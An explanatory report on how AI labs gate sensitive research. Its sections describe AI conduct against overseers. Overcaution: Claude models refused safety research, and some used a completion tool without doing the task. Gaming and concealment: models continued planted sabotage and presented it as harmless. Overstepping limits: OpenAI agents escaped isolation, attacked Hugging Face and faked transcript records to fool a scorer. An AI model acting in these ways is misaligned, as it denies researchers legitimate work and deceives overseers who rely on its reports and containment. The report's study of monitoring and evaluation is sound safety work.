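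For cybersecurity, Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that protect critical software access to its Mythos models. In later rounds, Anthropic gave priority to infrastructure providers, safety testers and maintainers of important open-source software, according to its June post *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The June round added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted teams looser safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic set out a plan to expand that program in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

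The two programmes merged on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative enough to "block most cyber work", and sets out three levels of access for those who qualify. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports an expected wait of a few days for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and incident investigation, and possibly a few weeks for Red Team Access, which adds authorised penetration testing. Qualifying organisations get Defense Access while they wait for Red Team Access. Specialized Access is for a small group allowed to test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic vets those applicants together with the US government, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*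 also reported.

Anthropic tested the effect of each access level by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

The middle result is the closest these programmes come to a published miss rate. Simulated attacks belong to the Red Team level, so the four successes suggest that safeguards set for defenders let through about 8% of the work they were supposed to stop. The test covered only ten different operations, so the true share could be much higher or lower, and some of the steps may have been legitimate defensive work. Anthropic can tolerate a few such misses more easily because it has already checked who the users are.

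Results from Glasswing give some evidence of the harm that one threshold for everybody would have done. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities that the partners and Anthropic's own scanning found have been rated critical or high severity. CNA reported that Anthropic believed the true impact was at least five times higher, because the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners. These are the company's own figures, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws. Still, if even a small share needed Mythos, blocking all vulnerability research would have left many serious flaws open for longer.

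Professional biologists waited longer for a comparable route. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented drug-design results obtained partly with Mythos models, but acknowledged that Anthropic's most capable model still blocked such tasks for outside scientists. The Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants by 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a similar scheme for institutions that already have service agreements with it. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims.

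Verification helps established institutions most. Individual researchers can qualify for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but no individual is eligible for Red Team Access. Participants also generally have to let Anthropic retain data to monitor for misuse. Because a vetted account can be stolen or misused by an employee, the Red Team level still blocks ransomware deployment in real time.

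Anthropic also lets business customers use some of Mythos 5's abilities through Claude Security, a narrower product that scans their code for flaws and suggests patches, without giving them open access to the model. A laboratory could treat some restricted findings in the same way. A safety team might send a model to an internal service that applies a sensitive training method and returns the result without revealing how the method works. This would suit a team that only wants a better-behaved model, but not a team that needs to understand why the method works.

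### Applying this to research findings

Written rules with detailed exceptions would carry over well. After a few months of review, a laboratory would know which harmless techniques its classifier keeps flagging. It could describe them in the rules, ask both safety and capabilities researchers to comment, and retrain the classifier. It could also check for new misses more easily than Anthropic can, because reviewers would already have judged every flagged item. At the 90% setting in the worked example, reviewers would confirm about 60 capability-relevant findings in the 59 days between Fable 5's launch and the biology revision. The laboratory could run the new classifier on those 60 and count how many it would release. This test would not cover findings that the old classifier had missed.

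A large safety margin is harder to justify for research than for Fable. When a Fable user's harmless question triggers the classifier, Opus answers it within seconds. A flagged research finding has no weaker version for the researcher to use while waiting, unless a reviewer can separate the conclusion from the method. A larger margin also adds items to the review queue, whereas the fallback to Opus needs no human decision.

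Vetting people in advance could shorten that queue. A Defense Access application takes a few days but happens only once, whereas every item flagged at the 90% setting waits 1.9 days. A laboratory could approve safety team members to share certain kinds of findings with each other, and keep item-by-item review for anything shared more widely. It could also copy the interim access by letting new members share less sensitive findings while they wait for approval. None of this would help with publication, because the eventual readers are unknown.

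An author whose finding is held can also appeal. Fable users can report a mistaken block, and security researchers can report jailbreaks through a bounty platform. A complaint about a block mainly helps Anthropic improve the classifier for later requests, while an appeal against a hold could release the finding itself. The author can explain the experiment's purpose, point out that the method is already public, or offer to remove the sensitive part. This is better information than a classifier gets from the text alone, though it comes from someone who wants the work released.

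Appeals would be much less useful if the agents wrote them, because an agent can produce a persuasive appeal for every flag with almost no effort. At the 90% setting, four full appeals a week would be enough to make the backlog grow. It would be sensible to accept only appeals signed by a person who has read the finding.

Some holds should end without an appeal because the information has since become public. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, a training method that a laboratory holds back in March may appear in someone else's paper in June. The reviewers should then release it, but they will notice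 only if someone checks the held items against new publications.

A laboratory can also screen its backlog again whenever it improves the classifier. At the 95% setting in the worked example, about 213 items would be waiting after 13 weeks. If the backlog had the same share of harmless items as the flags, a revision that cleared 85% of those would release about 160 at once. Tightening the classifier cannot undo earlier releases in the same way, because other people may already have read a finding that the laboratory should have held.

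## When the research model itself refuses: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a laboratory could lose safety work because the agent doing the research declines the task. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether models would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models often refused to do the research. This is only an analogy for capability screening, because the models objected to the research's purpose rather than to what it might reveal about building stronger systems.

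### A simulated laboratory

The Institute spent eight days from 13 November 2025 testing a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which it called Opus 4.5 Preview. It published its first results later that month in *Investigating models for misalignment*, which also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The full report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), adds OpenAI's GPT-5.

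Each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated leading AI company. The researchers ran the simulation with a modified version of Petri, in which another model (Sonnet 4.5) played the user and made up the result of every command. To make the simulation convincing, they inspected the traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and copied the program's tools.

The institute built each scenario from four choices. The motivation was the behaviour the research was meant to monitor or change. The activity was the method, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. A scenario contained a "replacement threat" if the model doing the work was also the one being altered. The fourth choice was whether the assistant worked with a user or alone.

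The safety motivations included making models less likely to resist shutdown or replacement, less likely to report wrongdoing that had not happened, and more likely to accept changes to their values. The ordinary motivations included better mathematics, better software tests and fewer errors when using tools.

### Why the models refused

Souly and colleagues compared five sets of scenarios. In three, they told the model playing the user to try to provoke sabotage.

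| Scenario set | Model being altered | Told to provoke sabotage? | Refusals by Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety motivations | The assistant itself | Yes | Frequent |
| Safety motivations, no threat | Another model | Yes | No overall difference from the set with a threat |
| Ordinary motivations | The assistant itself | Yes | Much less frequent |
| Ordinary motivations, no pressure | The assistant itself | No | Slightly up for Opus 4.5 Preview, down for Sonnet 4.5 |
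| Ordinary motivations, no pressure or threat | Another model | No | No overall difference from the set with a threat |

Opus 4.1 refused far less often than these two models, and the researchers saw no similar refusals from GPT-5.

The most informative comparison is between safety and ordinary motivations for altering the assistant itself. Refusals fell sharply when the purpose changed from safety to an ordinary one, although the methods, the threat and the pressure meant to provoke sabotage stayed the same. A classifier that looked only at methods could not have predicted this, because writing training data to reduce self-preservation involves much the same steps as writing it to improve mathematics.

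The test itself caused some refusals of ordinary work, because the model playing the user sometimes made a harmless task sound worse. For example, it turned a mathematics project into one that taught models to solve pupils' homework instead of explaining it. Removing the instruction to provoke sabotage reduced Sonnet's refusals but not Opus's, so the test setup cannot explain all of the refusals.

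When the models refused, they sometimes objected to the aim of the research, arguing that self-preservation could be valid or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. In other cases, they said a change to production models or training data was too far-reaching for an AI system to make, and offered only recommendations. They also objected to helping train themselves without human approval.

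That last objection did not explain the overall refusal rate, which stayed the same when the researchers made a different model the subject of the work. The assistants may have refused on other grounds, or, in a possibility Souly and colleagues raise, they may have assumed that the other model would replace them. Either way, a laboratory that addresses a model's stated objection may still not get the work done.

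The refusals were also inconsistent. Opus 4.5 Preview refused less when it could reason before answering. It sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking and should complete the task. Reasoning made little difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 refused. When the models worked alone, both sometimes refused at first, then complied after two or three automatic reminders to continue.

### What the refusal rates do not measure

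The researchers chose the safety motivations to elicit unusual behaviour, after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 Preview reacted, so these rates are not estimates of how often the models would refuse ordinary safety work. A sample of everyday interpretability or data-cleaning tasks might have produced very few refusals.

The same choice makes the comparison with GPT-5 less fair than it looks. The scenarios targeted subjects already known to be sensitive for two Claude models. GPT-5 may have its own sensitive subjects, which a test designed around Claude would probably miss. Still, its low refusal rate shows that a capable model can do this kind of work and rarely refuse.

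The rates also depend on how the researchers count refusals. After a refusal, the model playing the user could rewind the conversation and try another approach. If the assistant refused once and then agreed, the refusal rate for that scenario is 100% if any refusal counts, 0% if only the last attempt counts, and 50% if the attempts are averaged. Two published rates are comparable only if both use the same counting rule.

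Suspicion of being tested may also have raised the refusal rates. The possibility of being in a test came up in 26.5% of Sonnet 4.5's cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, and in 12.7% and 17.1% of Opus 4.5 Preview's. A suspected trick gives an assistant an extra reason to refuse, and a real request from a colleague might seem less suspicious.

However, the Institute's own staff ran into refusals twice in their daily work. One researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text describing the test scenarios, but the model declined to assist with research on deception or harmful capabilities. Another wanted Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers justifying the project, and Opus 4.5 Preview refused even then. Souly and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

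### What a refusal costs

An open refusal is usually a minor problem when a person is watching. Without going through a review queue, the researcher can explain the purpose, switch to another model or, for a task like formatting text, do it by hand.

Refusals do more damage when nobody is monitoring the model. In the autonomous scenarios, the assistant had a tool for reporting that it had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview frequently used it without attempting the task. A program that did not check for this would record the experiment as done, as it would with Fable 5's refusals.

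Long projects also give a model more chances to refuse. If a model declined 1% of experiments at random, about 18% of projects with 20 experiments would include at least one refusal. In practice, refusals would probably affect mainly a few teams, such as one studying self-preservation.

A laboratory could easily confuse these losses with the effects of its classifier. If it lowered the flagging threshold in the same month it adopted a new research model, a fall in finished safety experiments could come from either change. Recording refusals separately from flags would help. An automatic check that each "finished" experiment had produced some output would catch the most misleading cases.

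Some refusals are reasonable. A model that asks for human approval before changing a production system's training data is following a rule that many laboratories would want. But the model cannot easily tell whether someone has already given that approval. Access permissions, which managers can inspect and change, are a better way for the laboratory to enforce the rule than relying on each model's judgement.

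### The 2026 tests

The Institute repeated its tests on four newer Claude models and published the results in April 2026. In the expanded set of 297 scenarios, the models always worked alone. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues again found no spontaneous sabotage. Refusal rates were close to zero for Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7.

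The other two models were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Institute's summary gives no refusal rates for them, but Anthropic ran its own test, in which a user explained their background and project and then asked for help with safety research. In the Sonnet 4.6 system card, dated 17 February 2026, Anthropic reported that the model showed some improvement over all its 4.5 models but a "substantial regression" from Opus 4.6. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its next research model will refuse less than its current one. Running a few dozen of its typical safety tasks through each new model would reveal a large change before any project depended on that model.

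The Institute changed its scenarios and included none of the earlier study's models in the 2026 study, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changes to the models. Working autonomously is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview had often avoided tasks in autonomous scenarios too. Anthropic's test is better evidence that the models changed, because it compared the two generations directly.

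Anthropic's published remarks do not establish what caused the change. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic noted that the released model showed "somewhat fewer overrefusals" than the version the Institute had tested, so some of the change came within weeks. The Sonnet 4.6 card's passage on safety research reports the refusal test results without explaining them. Elsewhere in that card, Anthropic states that its automated behaviour tests inform general training decisions, but that it does not train on the test scenarios. Deliberate retraining is a plausible explanation, since Anthropic was measuring these refusals and regarded lower rates as better.

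The models' ability to recognise tests may also have affected the result. When asked, all four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, and the pre-release Opus 4.7 was notably prone to mentioning unprompted that it might be in a test. A model that recognised that its willingness to help was being tested might cooperate more than usual.

Kirk and colleagues also report that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task, so a lower refusal rate does not mean that a model finished the work. Partial completion could reflect limited ability, a misunderstanding or reluctance, and each would need a different remedy. For the researcher, a partial result can be worse than an open refusal because it can go unnoticed. The shortfall is easy to see when a model supplies 600 of 1,000 requested training examples, but a monitor tested on only the easy cases may look finished.

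Even so, the drop in refusals probably removed a real obstacle. Anthropic's August study, in which agents spent days retraining models to misbehave less, would have been much harder to run with an assistant that kept refusing such work.

It may be hard to learn whether the improvement lasts. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that the Institute did not get access to that model before its September release, the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of pre-release testing.

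### When every flag is a false alarm

The Institute's search for sabotage also shows how an automatic screen behaves when its target is extremely rare. A language model graded each transcript, using notes on what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like in that scenario. In the first study, it flagged a small share of transcripts. The researchers read some of these by hand, and all the ones they read were false positives. In most, the assistant had made a poor choice but justified it reasonably. The researchers' best guess was that the assistant had occasionally misunderstood the task.

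In the 2026 study, people again reviewed the flags and attributed them to the grader's errors.

The grader can still be useful despite these results. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, and a grader catches 90% of sabotage but wrongly flags 1% of honest work. Only about one flag in 112 would be correct, so a person who read 50 flagged transcripts would probably find no sabotage. But the grader would still reduce the number of transcripts to read by about 99%.

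Souly and colleagues found the grader hard to tune without confirmed cases of sabotage, so they relied on human reading instead. A capability screen should be easier to improve. In the worked example, about one in six flags at the 90% setting is correct, so reviewers would collect real cases every week.

In the 2026 study, the Institute had a separate model write realistic records of an assistant beginning to sabotage a project, then asked the model under test to continue from there. A laboratory could plant similar records to test its grader, although invented sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage.

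In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 never. UK AISI also compared each model's private reasoning with its output in cases where the model continued the sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about it. Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless in 65% of those cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

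So a model that almost never refuses may still do harmful work in some circumstances. The Institute notes that when a laboratory uses several models, one could take over another's unfinished work. This happens when a fallback occurs in the middle of a project, which is a reason to check the earlier steps before the second model continues.

### Why refusal is a poor capability screen

The assistants in the first study refused work on self-preservation much more often than work on better mathematics. A screen for capability relevance should usually flag the mathematics work more often, because a method that improves a model's mathematics is much more likely to help someone build a stronger system. A laboratory that relied on these refusals would slow its safety teams more than its capabilities teams and still let through most of the findings it wanted to hold back.

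A laboratory could instead instruct its agents to stop and report any result that looked useful for capabilities. The agent has seen the whole experiment, so it may notice something that a classifier reading the final write-up would miss. But the Institute's results suggest that such judgements could change with the amount of reasoning, a few reminders or a well-written justification. The laboratory would also have no score to adjust. Agents' reports would be more useful alongside the classifier, with any item that either one flagged going to review. This would catch more findings but also lengthen the review queue, so the laboratory would first need to measure how many extra false positives the agents produced.

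## Model designs as secrets: OpenAI, Anthropic and outside safety researchers in 2026

A classifier or an agent judges findings one at a time, but a company can also withhold a whole category of information. In 2026, Anthropic did this with its models' architectures (the designs of the networks), and OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating a suspected leak of similar information. People made these decisions without a classifier, so the case is only a comparison for automated screening. It is relevant because the same fact about a model's design can help a rival build a stronger model and help a safety researcher judge whether anyone can monitor that model.

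### What a design reveals about monitoring

Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can read this text, called the chain of thought, to check what an agent is planning. A 2025 paper quoted by The Wall Street Journal called the chain of thought a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led the paper before they joined OpenAI.

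A model's architecture limits how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down. A standard transformer produces each word fragment with one pass through a fixed stack of layers. With 100 layers, it can complete at most 100 dependent steps before writing, and any longer chain of reasoning must pass through the text. A design that sent its internal state through the same layers 50 times before writing could complete up to 5,000 steps. Such a model might solve harder problems with less text, but anyone monitoring the text would see less of its reasoning.

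A safety researcher needs to know whether a particular model uses such a design, but a sentence in a technical document disclosing this could also reveal that the design works, which a competitor would like to know.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI then let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour.

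METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of its inquiry at OpenAI. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, under contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used free model access worth about $400,000. They agreed to answer seven questions about the incident. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report.

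OpenAI's own cybersecurity classifiers also initially interfered with their use of a model to analyse the attack. OpenAI gave them a version without the classifiers, and METR calls this exemption crucial to the work.

#### From two days to six

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It first supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, then added about 200 more after the investigators asked for broader data. The full record of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the final day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

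On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that the full data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August. During that visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they could trace only three to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%.

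OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simple search and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. Some of the transcripts overlapped with the earlier set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. METR estimated that they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had faked commands or results in their own transcripts, and they found clear evidence of this in at least 96 cases. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its report would have relied on about 30% of the relevant activity and missed the tampering.

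OpenAI's own investigation was still under way and METR praised the company's openness, so secrecy may not have caused the early gaps. But access did cause friction inside OpenAI. According to The Wall Street Journal, Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to make sure that outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

#### What the redactions removed

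The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures, parts of the methodology and some context about how the main model was trained and used. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to internal models and their raw reasoning.

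The limit of 30 passages caused at least one small loss. One agent had reasoned about whether a tampering technique would fool the scorer, and seemed unsure. Readers cannot judge this passage for themselves, because it was not among the 30 and the investigators were too uncertain of its meaning to paraphrase it.

The missing training context could matter more. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The inquiry's terms had excluded that question. METR could therefore truthfully say that the redactions did not change its conclusions, even though nobody outside OpenAI could establish why the agents misbehaved. El Cronista reports that critics also objected to the narrow scope.

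In describing the inquiry's limits, METR writes more about scale than about secrecy. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, and they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. METR also disclosed that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but a company that can refuse the next inquiry has some influence over the wording of this report, even in passages where it redacts nothing.

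METR submitted its expanded report on 19 August, and OpenAI reviewed it in two rounds that took about four days in total, a rare measurement of how long such reviews take. That delay is tolerable for a long report awaiting publication, but it would be unworkable for the questions that investigators ask staff throughout the day.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the end of September. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's inquiry.

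According to The Wall Street Journal, the dispute began with a plan that Greenblatt drafted during the summer. It called for AI companies to avoid designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni shared a link to the plan with about two dozen OpenAI staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

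On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried that companies might start racing to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI fired the three about a week later.

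#### Two accounts

OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

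All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The three say in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak described disappearing messages as a basic security practice.

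Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

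OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The two sides may disagree about what happened, or only about which details were sensitive. A proposal to avoid certain designs has to include some information about them, and a safety researcher and a security officer could reasonably disagree about how much is too much. If OpenAI had a procedure for checking such material and approving it in writing, each check might have taken a day or two, but both sides would now have a record of what the company had allowed.

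#### Fear of talking to outsiders

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with OpenAI, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. The company points out that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

The fear would be rational even if OpenAI seldom punished anyone. Suppose an employee considers a useful conversation with an evaluator to be worth one day of work, and losing the job to be as bad as losing 500 days. By the basic rule for setting a threshold, the employee should stay silent if the chance of dismissal is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. Many will stay silent at much lower chances, because employees bear the whole risk while most of the benefit goes to other people. Korbak wants companies to write clear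 rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules could reduce the fear without loosening any restriction, because employees would know which subjects were safe.

The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

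### Who may look and who may publish

Altman's promise followed one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would take its secrets to another. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

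Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

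Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed. The letter called for independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Weak access is a problem even when evaluators can publish freely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators often get too little access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. They also argue that the European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

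The next day, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

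Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes architecture as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact. The two rules are compatible, since METR might learn some details from documents or code even if staff may not discuss them.

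METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier.

The four arrangements in this table show how much the terms varied within a few months. The terms of OpenAI's monitoring pilot come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and Apollo's come from its own announcement, which thezvi quotes.

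| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can redact | What evaluators can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face inquiry (July–August) | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews with staff | Anything not public, except the general scope and terms | Whether anything important to the conclusions is missing |
| METR and Redwood, test of OpenAI's monitoring (July–August) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information in a broad public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
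| METR at Anthropic (October) | Roughly what internal risk teams see, without architecture, customer data or privileged information | Narrow categories defined in advance | Whether the redactions were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

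The right to comment on redactions helps readers a lot, because without those comments they cannot tell a trivial cut from a serious one. But comments don't give readers the missing evidence, and there can be many redactions even when only narrow categories of information may be redacted. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

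Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

All of these terms depend on what the companies will accept. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, told El Cronista that most outside organisations have far less access than the full-time employee with the least access, and that changing this across the industry would probably take a binding mandate. David Krueger, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks governments should decide the level of access.

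### Excluding a category instead of reviewing each item

Unlike a flagging threshold, Anthropic's rule on architecture is a single decision made in advance for the whole category. Nobody estimates the risk of individual items or looks for harmless ones to release.

Excluding whole categories saves a great deal of time, because an Anthropic employee can immediately tell whether to answer a question from METR or decline it. In the worked example, suppose that a quarter of the 46.4 items flagged each week at the 90% setting concern architecture. If the laboratory withheld all of these without review, the mean wait for the others would fall from 1.9 days to about 0.5, but it would withhold 11.6 items a week indefinitely. Nearly ten of those would be harmless if they resembled the other flagged items.

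Employees also have to judge on the spot what the rule covers. The code that trains or runs a model describes its architecture, and a chart of how the model's speed varies with text length may do so too. After the events at OpenAI, employees might well interpret the rule broadly. Review would still be useful for these borderline cases, because a quick ruling could establish what staff may share in future.

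Excluding a whole category of findings from sharing could block the most urgent results of automated safety research. An agent might discover that a small change to a model's design improves its mathematics and halves the amount of reasoning it writes down. The improvement is relevant to capabilities, while the drop in written reasoning is a warning to whoever monitors the model. A reviewer could send the warning to the monitoring team and restrict the details of the change, but a rule that kept all findings about architecture from that team would withhold both.

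#### The question that evaluators cannot answer

An evaluator who doesn't know a model's architecture cannot work out the maximum amount of reasoning the model could do without writing it down. METR or Apollo can still give a model problems that need many steps, forbid it to write anything before the answer, and see how hard a problem it can solve. They can also train a model to pursue a hidden aim and check whether a monitor notices.

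Such tests show what a model did under particular conditions. A model that fails at ten hidden steps may be unable to do them, or the evaluators may not have found the right prompt, or the model may be concealing its ability. If evaluators knew how many layers the model has and whether it reuses them, they would have an upper limit on hidden steps that does not depend on the model's cooperation. The limit might be too high to reassure anyone, but evaluators would then know that they could not rely on reading the text.

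This matters for Apollo's assignment because one of the four claims it will assess at OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion "would be detectable". Apollo can find evidence against this claim by catching a model that hides its reasoning, but evidence for it is harder to get from tests alone.

The problem grows when a company changes its model design. Evaluators might spend months establishing that a monitor works well on one model, and the next model might reason differently. If they cannot ask about architecture, they may not know that their earlier results no longer apply. If a company agreed to avoid opaque designs, as Balesni and Greenblatt proposed, everyone else would also have to trust that it was keeping the agreement.

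### The case for secrecy

The companies have good reasons to guard architectures more closely than other information. An architecture is easy to leak because an expert may explain the main idea in a few sentences. Keeping an evaluator's laptop in the building prevents them from copying a dataset, but they can still remember an idea. Anthropic gave the high risk of leaks as its reason for excluding model architectures, according to The Wall Street Journal. It could not take back a leaked design, and a rival with weaker safeguards could use the design to catch up. Several safety groups withhold some of their own findings for the same reason.

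Evaluators also talk to several laboratories. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an evaluator's careless remark could reveal one company's secret to its competitor. Barring individual evaluators from working with two laboratories at once would reduce that risk, but it would leave fewer people available in a small profession and make it harder to compare the companies' practices.

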